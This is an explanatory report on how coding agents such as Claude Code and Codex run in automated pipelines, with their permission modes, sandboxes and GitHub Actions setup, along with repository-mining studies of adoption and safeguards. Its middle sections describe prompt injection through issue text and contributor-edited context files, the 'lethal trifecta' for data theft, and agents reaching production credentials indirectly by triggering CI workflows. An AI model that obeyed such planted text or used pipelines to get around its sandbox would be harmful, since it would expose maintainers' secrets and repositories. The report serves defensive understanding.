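# Agentic Coding Tools in Automated Pipelines: How Developers Use Them, How They Fail and How the Failures Are Contained

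## How coding agents run inside automated pipelines

An agentic coding tool, or coding agent, is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer can type requests to the agent at a terminal and watch it work. The agent can also run unattended, started by a script, a schedule or an event in a code repository.

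A pipeline is a sequence of automated steps that build, test, review, release or process something. The most familiar kind in software is continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), in which a service builds and tests a program whenever somebody changes it and releases the new version if the tests pass. Data teams run pipelines that collect records, clean them and load them into a database every night. Machine-learning teams run pipelines that prepare training data, train a model, score it on examples held back from training and publish it if the score is high enough.

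The issue labeller on Codex's own public repository is a small example of a coding agent running in an automated pipeline. The repository is on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, and members of the public can open issues there to report bugs or request features. An automated process passes the text of each new issue to Codex, Codex chooses labels, and a short script attaches them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a simplified version of the file that defines this process.

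### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The harness handles everything that touches a file or a network. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as the software scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow, and the agent as the system that calls the model repeatedly inside an environment.

One cycle of the loop goes as follows:

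1. The harness assembles the task, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a proposed action, such as reading a particular file or running a particular command.
3. The harness checks the proposed action against its permission settings. It then executes the action, refuses it or asks a person.
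4. The harness adds the result to the text (the file's contents, the command's output or the refusal) and sends everything back to the model.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no further action. Anthropic describes the same cycle for its Agent SDK, a package that lets programmers control Claude Code from their own software. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the activity into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

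Suppose a new issue on the Codex repository reports a crash when the program opens a settings file on Windows. The model may return labels in a single cycle, or first propose searching the source code for the file's name to find out which component reads it. In that case, the harness runs the search and sends the matching lines back to the model, which returns the labels in the second cycle. The maintainers did not fix the number or order of these steps in advance, as they would have in an ordinary script. By the second cycle, the model's input includes text from the stranger who opened the issue and from whoever wrote the matching source files.

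### Permission modes and sandboxes

The check in step 3 follows settings that the operator chooses. In Claude Code the broadest of them is the permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without a person's approval. Anthropic documented these modes in November 2026:

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the working directory and read-only commands | Default for `claude -p`, the unattended form |
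| acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands inside the working directory | Sessions where the developer reviews the changes afterwards |
| plan | Reading and exploration; edits to source files generally wait until a person approves a plan | Research before a change |
| auto | Most actions, subject to review by a second model, the classifier | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions |
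| dontAsk | Read-only actions and whatever the operator approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest | CI jobs and other restricted environments |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Only when the operator selects it |

Operators can refine the permission mode with individual allow and deny rules. According to Anthropic, the Agent SDK's harness applies deny rules before the mode and allow rules after it, so a deny rule holds even in bypassPermissions. If a call is still undecided, the harness passes it to a function in the operator's own program or, under dontAsk, refuses it.

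Permission settings govern whether the harness executes an action, while a sandbox limits which files and networks the resulting process can reach. The operating system or a container enforces that limit, so it also covers any other programs the process starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox mode, which sets what the agent's commands can do, from its approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask. Codex implements the sandbox with the system's Seatbelt mechanism on macOS and with bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The two Linux tools restrict what a process can see and which system calls it can make.

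Codex has three common sandbox modes. According to OpenAI, `read-only` lets the agent inspect files but requires approval to edit them or run commands, `workspace-write` also lets it edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder, and `danger-full-access` removes the file and network restrictions. In `workspace-write`, network access is off by default, and the folders that hold the repository's history and Codex's project settings stay read-only even though they are inside the writable area.

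### Headless runs

In an interactive session, a permission prompt shows the developer what Claude is about to do and offers a choice of answers. In a headless run, no developer is there to answer. A script or an event starts the run, usually with the command `claude -p` or `codex exec`, or through the vendor's GitHub action. The harness runs the loop, prints the final answer and exits with a status code that the next command in the script can test.

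Claude Code and Codex both restrict unattended agents by default. In current versions of Claude Code, a headless run with no mode set starts in Manual, and the harness refuses any action that would have produced a prompt unless the operator has arranged some other form of approval, such as an allow rule. `codex exec` starts in the read-only sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*. To get useful work out of an unattended agent, the operator has to grant it authority beforehand. The operator therefore decides what to allow during configuration, before anyone has seen the input, rather than at the moment of the action, when a person could see the exact command.

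Interactive sessions now differ less from headless runs. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions in place of the developer, who no longer approves each command by default but can still interrupt, answer a question or take over. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to prompting the developer for approval. In a headless run, unless the operator has connected a substitute for the approval prompt, Claude Code skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

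A refusal therefore does not necessarily stop a run. Anthropic provides a setting for unattended jobs that removes the tools that need a person's answer, and tells the model that nobody can approve the request and that it should not retry. With streaming output, the final message lists the refused actions. An operator has to check that list as well as the exit status to know whether the agent was able to do everything it attempted. Missing tools can also go unnoticed. If the configuration entry for an external tool server is invalid, Claude Code skips the server and the run can still exit cleanly. Codex lets the operator mark a server as required, so that the run ends with an error if the server fails to start.

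`claude -p` also omits the trust dialog. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the developer to confirm that they trust a folder before it runs certain material found there. By default, `claude -p` runs the automatic commands and connects to the tool servers specified in the project's files, even if nobody has ever trusted the folder. For scripts, Anthropic recommends a "bare" mode, which skips these commands and servers, and plans to make it the default for headless runs.

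Because another program usually reads the result, both vendors let the operator require a fixed structure for the answer. For example, an agent that labels issues might have to return an object containing a list of label names. The structure makes the answer easy to parse but doesn't ensure that the labels suit the issue.

### Context files, skills, plugins and tool servers

Besides the task, the model reads standing instructions for the project from a context file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex. These instructions might cover how to run the tests or which naming conventions to follow. The harness loads the file automatically at the start of a session. Maintainers of an issue labeller might use a context file to explain when to apply the labels "bug" and "enhancement".

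Other components extend the agent's instructions or its reach. Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, describe those of Claude Code and trace when each comes into play:

- A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of work. Only its name and description load at first; the full text loads when the model selects the skill for the task at hand.
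- A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, e.g. a style checker after every file edit. The model has no say in whether it runs.
- A subagent carries out part of the task in a separate context, with its own instructions and a restricted set of tools, and returns only its result.
- A tool server gives the agent access to an outside system such as a database or an issue tracker, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
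- A plugin is a package that can contain any of these, for reuse across projects.

These components differ in how strictly they constrain the agent. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which he checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, divides the controls into four layers. He classes instruction as advisory, and permission enforcement, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as enforced. A sentence in CLAUDE.md that forbids changes to the release script makes such changes less likely, but the harness will still execute one if the permission settings allow it. If a deny rule covers that file, the harness blocks the edit.

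A context file can contain the maintainers' policy or a stranger's text, depending on which copy of the repository the agent uses. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository that others can review before it is merged. An agent that reviews one often works on a copy with the change already applied. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *GitInject* that this copy includes any context file the contributor has added or altered. The command-line tools they examined load that file as authoritative instructions before the review begins.

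### Writing a pipeline, and being a step in one

Developers use coding agents on pipelines in two ways. In the first, the agent writes the pipeline. A developer might ask it for a workflow file, a deployment script or a job that loads sales records into a warehouse. Colleagues can read the file before they merge it. After that, the file usually runs without any model, and any mistake in it recurs at every run until somebody corrects the file.

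In the second, the agent is a step in the pipeline, as the issue labeller is. The pipeline calls it on every run, and it makes a new judgement each time based on new input. Reviewers can examine the prompt and the permissions beforehand, but not the decisions the model will make.

An agent's step in a pipeline can be very small. In one of OpenAI's examples, a command fetches a list of comments from a web service and passes it to `codex exec` with a one-sentence instruction from the maintainer. `codex exec` then arranges the first twenty comments as a table and writes them to a file. Other examples summarise failing tests or draft release notes from recent changes.

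Descriptions of machine-learning pipelines are harder to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, has research agents work overnight to raise evaluation metrics and leave finished pull requests for review in the morning. It also describes an agent loop that Adobe's merchandising team uses to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, with engineers receiving pull requests at the end. These brief customer stories from a vendor's product announcement show that companies use agents this way, but not how often the results are good.

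The two uses overlap when an agent can edit or start a pipeline that has more privileges than the agent does. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an execution environment and a set of privileges, and attributes the risk to privileges that exceed what the task requires. His example is an agent in a sandboxed container that can trigger CI/CD workflows. Those workflows may run with production credentials that the container lacks, which gives the agent indirect access that the sandbox does not limit. As a partial safeguard, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks a commit that would make a CI workflow pass a secret to a new destination, whether or not the commit itself triggers the pipeline.

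### The GitHub Actions execution model

GitHub Actions is GitHub's built-in service for running pipelines. A maintainer describes each pipeline in a workflow file, which Wang and colleagues break down into a few parts. A trigger is the event that starts the workflow, such as a new issue, a pull request, a scheduled time or a manual request. The workflow contains one or more jobs, each of which runs on a machine called a runner. A job is a sequence of steps, and each step either runs commands directly or calls an action, a reusable component that somebody has published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that runs their coding agent, and a workflow that calls such an action is an agentic workflow.

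GitHub also gives the run data about the event, such as the title, body and number of a new issue. A maintainer writes a placeholder in the workflow file, and GitHub replaces it with the value during the run. The placeholder can appear in a command, a setting or inside an agent's prompt. Jobs can pass results to one another in much the same way, as named outputs.

A run gets its authority from two kinds of credentials. GitHub issues the repository token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets the steps read code, edit issues, open pull requests or act on the repository in other ways that the workflow's permissions allow. Secrets are credentials that maintainers store with the repository, such as the password to a package registry or the key for a model provider's service. OpenAI warns against exposing the model key to an entire job that also runs code from the repository, because a build script, a test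 or a compromised action in the same job could read it. Its GitHub action starts a proxy for the key to reduce that exposure.

The trigger determines what an outside contribution can access. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account. With the trigger `pull_request`, GitHub by default gives a run from a public fork a read-only token and withholds the repository's other secrets, because the proposed code may be hostile. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub uses the workflow file from the receiving repository, makes that repository's secrets available and can provide a token with write access. The contributor's code is not on the runner unless a step fetches it, but a workflow that does so puts untrusted files on a runner with access to the repository's credentials.

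This scheme is awkward for agents, because an agent ordinarily needs a secret to call its model. When Isbarov and colleagues set up Google's Gemini workflow for their experiments, they changed its trigger from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that runs from forks would have the repository's secrets. A maintainer who wants automatic review of every outside contribution faces the same choice. Issues don't involve forks, so a workflow triggered by a new issue runs in the repository's own context, with its secrets, even when a stranger wrote the issue.

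### From a new issue to its label

The whole path of the labeller runs through two jobs, and the authority changes hands several times along the way.

1. **A user opens an issue.** The user controls the title and the body. In the threat model of Wang and colleagues such a person cannot change the workflow files, the repository's settings or its secrets.
2. **GitHub starts the workflow.** The trigger is the opening of an issue. GitHub creates a run under the rules that the maintainers wrote, and attaches the issue's title, body and number.
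3. **The first job calls Codex.** GitHub inserts the title and body into the prompt, below the maintainers' request to choose labels, and OpenAI's action runs the agent loop. The action can restrict who may set it off, but this workflow admits every user, as a labeller for public issues must. The job needs the key for OpenAI's service. It has no need for permission to change anything in the repository.
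4. **Codex returns its answer.** The maintainers have asked for a list of labels in a fixed format. The action exposes the agent's final message as an output, and the first job passes it on under the name `labels`.
5. **The second job applies the labels.** It starts after the first has finished. An ordinary script reads the list and calls GitHub's command-line tool once for each label. No model runs in this job, but it needs a token that can edit issues.

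By the time the model answers in step 4, it may have read text from several authors:

| Text | Author | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in instructions and tool descriptions | OpenAI | Tells the model how to work within the harness |
| The request for labels and the answer format | The repository's maintainers | The task |
| AGENTS.md, if the job has a copy of the repository | The maintainers | Standing instructions for the project |
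| The issue's title and body | Whoever opened the issue | Material to classify |
| Source files and command output that the agent looks up | Past contributors, and the programs that ran | Background evidence |

The split into two jobs keeps the permission to edit issues away from the agent. OpenAI uses a similar split in its published example for repairing failed builds. The job that runs Codex can read the repository but not write to it, and it saves its changes as a patch file. A separate job, which has write access but not the model key, applies the patch and opens a pull request with a note asking for review before merging.

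The labeller has no comparable review. In the simplified workflow, the script in step 5 applies whatever labels it finds in the list. An agent without write access can still determine what happens in the repository, because the second job uses its own permissions to act on the agent's text. A wrong label does little harm, and a maintainer can remove it in seconds.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

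The table above gives each text a role, but the model receives them all as language in one context. Prompt injection occurs when someone places an instruction in material the agent is supposed to process, and the agent follows it. In the labeller, a user might write an ordinary bug report but add a sentence asking the agent to label the issue as urgent. The maintainers meant the report as something to classify, but if the model treats that sentence as part of its task, the issue receives the label.

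Programmers have long known about a related problem, script injection, in which a program inserts a user's text into a command and the computer executes part of that text as code. The usual defences rely on syntax, such as quoting or escaping characters that have a special meaning. Wang and colleagues note that injection into an agentic workflow needs no valid code because it works through the meaning of the text. A sentence such as "this should have high priority" could be a reporter's honest opinion or an attempt to steer the agent, and syntax rules cannot distinguish the two.

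They also distinguish two routes by which the influence can take effect. In the first, Prompt-to-Agent, the outsider's text changes how the agent uses its tools during the loop. In the second, Prompt-to-Script, the text changes the agent's answer, and a later script acts on it. The labeller has both routes. One weakness of the design is that restricting the agent's tools narrows only the first.

The damage an injection can do depends on what else the agent can reach. Isbarov and colleagues recount that the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an instruction from a stranger, collect something confidential and send it away. The combination is necessary for stealing data through an injection, but not for every prompt injection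 attack, although Isbarov and colleagues call it the precondition for such attacks. A user who only wants an agent to apply a false label or approve a bad pull request needs neither private data nor an outgoing channel.

The issue labeller has to read untrusted content because its job is to label issues written by strangers. The code is public, so the private data is mainly credentials: the model key, which the proxy is meant to keep out of the agent's reach, and any token the job holds. The outgoing channel is harder to identify. Switching off the network for the agent's commands closes the obvious one, but an agent that can comment on a public issue can still publish information there. Even its final message can leak information if a later step copies it somewhere outsiders can read. To judge whether all three elements are present, a maintainer therefore has to check both the sandbox around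 the agent and what later jobs in the workflow do with its output.

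## How engineers build these pipelines: evidence from public repositories

A public repository on GitHub contains the project's workflow files, its standing instructions for agents and a dated history of changes to both. Researchers can search thousands of these histories to find out which agents projects use, what starts them and what they are allowed to do. This method, called repository mining, covers only public projects, so it misses the private repositories where most companies keep their pipelines.

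### How many projects use coding agents

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agentic Much?* that between 22.20% and 28.66% of active GitHub projects had adopted a coding agent as of 21 February 2026. They searched 128,018 projects for four kinds of trace: files that configure or instruct an agent, commits that name an agent as author or co-author, branch names that follow an agent's convention, and labels on pull requests.

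The lower figure counts 15,467 projects with file-level traces and 12,951 with traces only in their commits or pull requests. The higher figure allows for use that leaves no trace. Only 61.03% of the projects with file-level traces also had an identifiable agent commit, partly because developers can switch off the line that credits the agent. Robbes and colleagues assumed that their commit search missed users at the same rate among projects without agent files, which raises the 12,951 to about 21,220. They describe the result as a very rough approximation.

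These traces show that somebody used an agent on the project, but usually not whether a person was watching. Far fewer projects call an agent from their CI workflows. *GHAgentCI* (2026), by Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, started from 196,938 repositories with at least 300 commits and some activity in the preceding year, selected without regard to agent use. It found agentic workflows in the histories of 6,345, or about 3.2%. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. The two studies selected repositories differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

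### Finding agent calls in workflow files

An agentic workflow often has an ordinary file name, so Ogenrwot and colleagues wrote a program, cai-miner, that reads the contents of each revision. It accepts four kinds of strong evidence:

- a step that uses a vendor's action, such as Anthropic's `claude-code-action`
- a shell command that starts an agent, such as `claude -p` or `codex exec`
- a header that GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for writing workflows in Markdown, puts into the files it generates
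- the reserved file name for setting up the environment in which GitHub's Copilot agent works

In GHAgentCI, a model provider's key or web address is weak evidence, which does not make a workflow agentic on its own, because an ordinary application that uses a language model may contain either. The Copilot setup file does make a workflow agentic, although it prepares the agent's environment without calling the agent, so the dataset's definition is slightly wider than "a workflow in which a step calls a coding agent".

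To validate the program, two of the researchers independently inspected 576 records without seeing how it had classified them. They confirmed 96.1% of the matches on vendor actions, 98.8% of those on GitHub Agentic Workflows and 81.9% of those on shell commands, some of which only installed or mentioned an agent. The program also misses real calls. Of 96 records with only weak evidence, 41 involved a working agent. The researchers also found calls in 11 of 200 workflows that the program had passed over but that contained words such as "agent". Neither check shows what share of all agent calls the program finds.

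The resulting dataset contains 15,928 workflow histories with 159,878 revisions, from July 2023 to October 2026.

### What the agents do and how workflows call them

Most agentic workflows read and assess other people's contributions. Ogenrwot and colleagues classified 38.4% of the 9,265 workflows in place at the latest snapshot as review and 34.4% as triage, the sorting of incoming issues and requests. Only 5.7% were for implementation, in which the agent writes the change itself. They inferred these tasks from the workflow files and regard the labels as exploratory, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the issue labeller on Codex's repository is a more typical pipeline component than an agent that repairs code overnight.

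The way workflows call agents has changed quickly. The following table gives the share of newly agentic workflows that used each mechanism:

| Mechanism | 2025 Q2 | 2026 Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's action | 73.9% | 42.1% |
| Command-line call | 7.3% | 27.6% |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | 0.4% | 26.6% |
| Copilot setup file | 18.4% | 3.7% |

The choice also depends on the agent. Vendor actions account for 77% of Claude workflows, command-line calls for 51% of Codex workflows, and GitHub Agentic Workflows for 48% of Copilot workflows.

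Because of this shift, researchers who search only for vendor actions now miss more than half of new agentic workflows. Maintainers who call `codex exec` directly have to find a substitute for the protections built into OpenAI's action, such as its key proxy.

### Declared safeguards

Ogenrwot and colleagues also recorded which safeguards each workflow file declares. Among workflows that start from an issue or a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% declare what the repository token may do. When these workflows use a vendor's action, they pin it to an exact commit 24% of the time. Without such a pin, whoever controls the action's repository can change the code that the workflow runs. Scheduled and manually started workflows restrict who can start them less often, but they more often declare the token's permissions and pin the action.

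Maintainers thus tend to control access where strangers can reach the workflow. That is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't specify what the agent is allowed to do if an outsider's text arrives by another route. For example, a trusted maintainer may ask the agent to examine an issue that a stranger wrote.

The most exposed group in the dataset is a small one, the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target`, the trigger that can expose secrets to runs from forks. Only 55% of them restrict who can start them. The other 45% are not necessarily exploitable, because that also depends on what the workflow fetches and what the agent can do.

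A workflow file that does not specify token permissions may still be subject to strict ones, because GitHub applies the default of the repository or organisation. Defaults also cover undeclared settings in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Of the 1,120 Markdown sources that the researchers examined, 50.8% declare a custom network policy and 2.7% an explicit sandbox, and the rest use the system's defaults. Workflow files also record only what maintainers configured, not how often a workflow ran, what the agent did or whether anybody used its answer.

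### How long agentic workflows last

Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that developers remove all agentic workflows from 10% of the repositories that adopt them within one month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. In another 174 repositories, developers removed the workflows on the day they added them.

The 44% is a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method that medical researchers use to estimate survival when they have followed some patients for only part of the period. The method suits this data because many repositories adopted agents less than a year before the latest snapshot. A simple count gives a lower figure of 27.5%, since 4,598 of the 6,345 repositories (72.5%) still had an agentic workflow at that snapshot. The estimate is less certain for some agents than for others. For example, only 21 of the repositories that began with Codex had a full year of observation.

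The dataset does not include reasons for the removals. Maintainers may have found the agent's comments unhelpful or the agent too expensive. They may also have moved the call to a reusable workflow in another repository, which the program would record as a removal even though the agent still runs. Some removals were probably organisation-wide decisions. For example, 33 repositories of the infrastructure company Pulumi dropped their Copilot setup files together, and 32 repositories for R packages stopped using an agent on 13 September 2026. The estimate counts each such decision dozens of times, so the 44% figure does not measure the share of engineering teams that tried an agent and rejected it.

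### Workflows written in Markdown

GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw) lets developers write a workflow mostly in ordinary language. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and analyses 1,248 workflow files from 276 repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

Each file begins with frontmatter, a block of settings that specifies the trigger, permissions, model and available tools. The body explains the task to the agent in prose. A compiler translates the file into a standard GitHub Actions workflow with a name ending in `.lock.yml`, which GitHub runs when the trigger occurs. The generated file contains a warning against editing it by hand. To change the workflow, developers edit the Markdown source and compile it again.

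One short file from the KubeStellar project defines a workflow that starts when somebody assigns an issue. Its frontmatter allows the workflow to write to issues and add at most three labels. The body instructs the agent to check that the assignee is Copilot and that the issue already has the label `ai-fix-requested`. If both are true, the agent should add two more labels and post no comment.

The system enforces the cap in the frontmatter, but the request not to comment is only advisory. Developers can state a rule in both the frontmatter and the body. For example, a workflow in Microsoft's `dotnet/aspnetcore` repository asks the agent to post at most one comment, and its frontmatter sets the same maximum. Khelifi and colleagues recommend using the frontmatter for firm limits and the body for conditions that need explanation.

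### Three cooperating workflows in dotnet/runtime

The repository `dotnet/runtime`, which contains the core of Microsoft's .NET platform, has three gh-aw workflows that together look after its CI system:

1. Every 12 hours, a scanning workflow has an agent investigate failed CI runs and file issues about them.
2. A repair workflow reads those issues, consults skills with specialist guidance and attempts a fix. The agent opens a draft pull request or, if it cannot establish a fix, asks the people responsible for that part of the code.
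3. Once a day, a feedback workflow has an agent assess the results of the other two, along with the maintainers' comments. It can then propose changes to the Markdown instructions in another draft pull request.

Each workflow runs on its own schedule and finds the earlier work in issues, pull requests and run records. None starts another directly. Existing issues and pull requests help the agents avoid repeating work, and one tracker issue records where the feedback workflow's last run stopped.

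Khelifi and colleagues trace one change through this system. The repair agent tried to modify a cryptography test specific to one platform, and the maintainers rejected the attempt. The feedback workflow then proposed a rule to refer such cases to the relevant specialists. An automated push of the rule failed, but the workflow saved the proposal as an issue. People later reviewed a pull request that added the rule to the instructions and merged it on 29 July 2026.

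Here, an agent helps write the instructions for later agents, and a person must approve its proposal before the next run. The case shows that such a loop can work in a large project, but not how common the arrangement is or how many of the repair agent's fixes were good.

### The size and upkeep of Markdown workflows

The files are much longer than typical prompts. The median body has 556.5 words, the median frontmatter has 58 lines, and 62.1% of the files contain code blocks. To know what a workflow may do, a reviewer has to read both the body and the frontmatter.

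Developers also continue to revise them. Khelifi and colleagues followed 348 files from 43 projects over four months, and developers were still changing 78.2% of the files in the fourth month. That figure probably overstates typical maintenance, because the study included only files whose first and last observed changes were at least 120 days apart, which excluded any file that nobody changed after the first week.

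Edits were heaviest at the start. The median project changed 31.2 lines per 100 in the first month and 5.6 in the second, with no significant difference between later months. In the median project, 74.5% of the changes touched the frontmatter and 50.0% touched the body, and some touched both. Developers therefore seem to adjust schedules, permissions and tools more often than they rewrite the task.

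Sharing workflow sources between projects makes this upkeep harder to follow. Of 365 projects with generated workflows, 108 used a Markdown source from another repository for at least one workflow. Recompiling that source may bring in new instructions or permissions that the project's own maintainers never discussed. Khelifi and colleagues advise treating a shared source like any other external dependency, by pinning its version and reviewing changes before adopting them.

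### What the instructions cover

The researchers classified the bodies of 288 files by hand to find out what developers ask for. Nearly all describe a task (97.6%) and an output (95.8%). Most also specify a required sequence of steps (88.2%) and limit which files, repositories or actions are in scope (76.7%). Fewer (38.2%) set budgets for time, retries or cost.

Safety instructions are less common. A quarter of the files contain them, and 27 files (9.4%) address prompt injection. One of the 27, from a workflow that generates programming libraries in Microsoft's Azure project, includes instructions for the agent to treat issues and comments as untrusted and never to follow commands found in them.

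The 9.4% is best understood as a measure of how often authors mentioned the problem, and the other 90.6% may still be defended. The classification covered only the text of the body, so it left out protections in the frontmatter, in imported files and in gh-aw itself. Some workflows also never read text written by strangers.

### Context files, skills and subagents

Most projects that configure coding agents use a context file and little else. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of configuration, including context files, skills, subagents, hooks and connections to tool servers. They found at least one in 2,853 of 32,564 established open-source projects in February 2026. Of those 2,853, 90.6% had a context file, but only 158 defined skills and 131 defined subagents.

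Even among skills, which can include scripts and reference documents, 514 of the 601 that Galster and colleagues found consisted of the instruction file alone. These projects rely mainly on what the previous section called advisory controls. They may have more enforced controls than their files show, though, because some settings are stored outside the repository. For example, developers set up Copilot's tool-server connections on GitHub's website.

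Context files mostly cover how to get the software to build and work. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories and found test procedures in 75.9%, implementation details in 70.8% and architecture descriptions in 68.1%. Security appeared in 14.8%. In *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025), Santos, Costa and colleagues found that architecture was the most common topic, appearing in 72.6% of 328 files from popular Claude Code projects.

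Instruction files for coding agents rarely cover pipelines. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), an earlier study of 253 CLAUDE.md files by Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, found instructions on deployment, release or CI/CD in only 9.5% of them, while 77.1% had commands for building and running the program. Those files date from the first months after Claude Code's release, and habits may have changed since. If they have not, an agent that edits a workflow file usually does so without project-specific guidance on releases or credentials.

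*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looks at security rules in context files and examines whether Claude Code could enforce them through a permission, a sandbox setting or another built-in control. Where it could, writing the rule only in the context file gives weaker protection than using the control.

### Conflicting and outdated instructions

A project whose developers use several agents may keep an instruction file for each. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, studied 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from agents. In the more popular half of the repositories, 42.2% of those with instruction files had them in more than one format. The researchers compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections and judged that 16.1% gave divergent guidance.

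One example is Dawarich, an open-source program for recording location history. Its AGENTS.md calls for checking JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome. Two agents that read different instruction files could therefore each follow their instructions and format the same code differently. A developer might notice this in an interactive session, but in a pipeline it could cause a failed check or a series of pointless formatting changes.

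A simple remedy is to keep the instructions in one place. Galster and colleagues found 344 CLAUDE.md files that did little more than refer to another file, usually AGENTS.md.

The evidence on how often developers update context files is mixed. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues concluded that developers revise them often, through small additions. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of the files they analysed had only one recorded modification, but their dataset consists of agents' pull requests, so it would miss changes that developers made in other ways. In the much larger sample of Robbes and colleagues, 21.8% of projects with visible agent files never changed them after adding them. A sizeable minority of agents therefore probably work from instructions that nobody has revisited.

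These counts also don't measure whether the instructions help. Khelifi and colleagues cite one experiment in which AGENTS.md files were associated with shorter running times and less output, and another, from ETH Zurich, in which context files did not generally improve task success. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarises the ETH Zurich result more negatively, saying that the files tended to lower success and raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%.

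### Agents as authors of CI/CD configuration

Agents also write and edit the pipelines. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined a dataset of pull requests by Codex, Devin, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot. In 8,031 of them, from 1,605 repositories, the agent had changed a YAML file. GitHub Actions and many other systems use YAML for configuration.

CI/CD configuration made up about 1.1% of the agents' 711,923 file changes. The paper's abstract gives 3.25%, but the counts in its main text show that this figure covers all 23,161 changes to YAML files, not only the 7,817 that concerned CI/CD. GitHub Actions accounted for 96.77% of the CI/CD changes. About 7% of pull requests (2,383 of 33,580) included a CI/CD change.

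Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests with CI/CD changes and 71.80% of the others. Ghaleb also compared 99,930 completed workflow runs. The success rate was 75.59% for pull requests that changed GitHub Actions files and 74.87% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results vary considerably by agent:

| Agent | Merged, with CI/CD changes | Merged, without | Successful runs, with CI/CD changes | Successful runs, without |
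|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% | 64.00% | 64.12% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% | 83.16% | 81.26% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% | 78.44% | 72.36% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% | 83.13% | 79.10% |
| Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% | 74.75% | 68.77% |
| All five | 67.77% | 71.80% | 75.59% | 74.87% |

For three of the five agents, maintainers merged pull requests with CI/CD changes more often than those without, but for all five agents combined, they merged them less often. The combined rate therefore depends partly on how many pull requests each agent contributed to each group. Copilot has the largest gap between the two groups, reported as 17.75 percentage points in the detailed results but 15.63 in the abstract.

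Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. The data show only that workflows succeeded about equally often on both kinds of pull request, and he notes that the CI/CD changes may have been simpler or more carefully tested. Workflow success is also different from acceptance by maintainers, since Codex had the highest merge rates in the table but the lowest success rates.

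A successful run is a limited test of a pipeline. A workflow with far more permissions than it needs will pass as easily as one with only the permissions it needs, and a deployment job that starts only after merging may not have run when the reviewer looks at the result. The dataset also dates from October 2025, so its agents are about a year older than those in the latest GHAgentCI snapshot.

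## What companies, surveys and usage data report

Public repositories reveal only a minority of the people who use coding agents. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared their public data with GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that it identified 24.2% of the developers who used asynchronous agents, which work on a task alone and return a pull request. Information about everyone else comes mainly from vendors, who have detailed logs of how their products are used but also a financial interest in those products, and from companies that open their records to researchers.

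### How long Claude Code runs and how closely people watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works in one turn, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile lengthened from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled within weeks.

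Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

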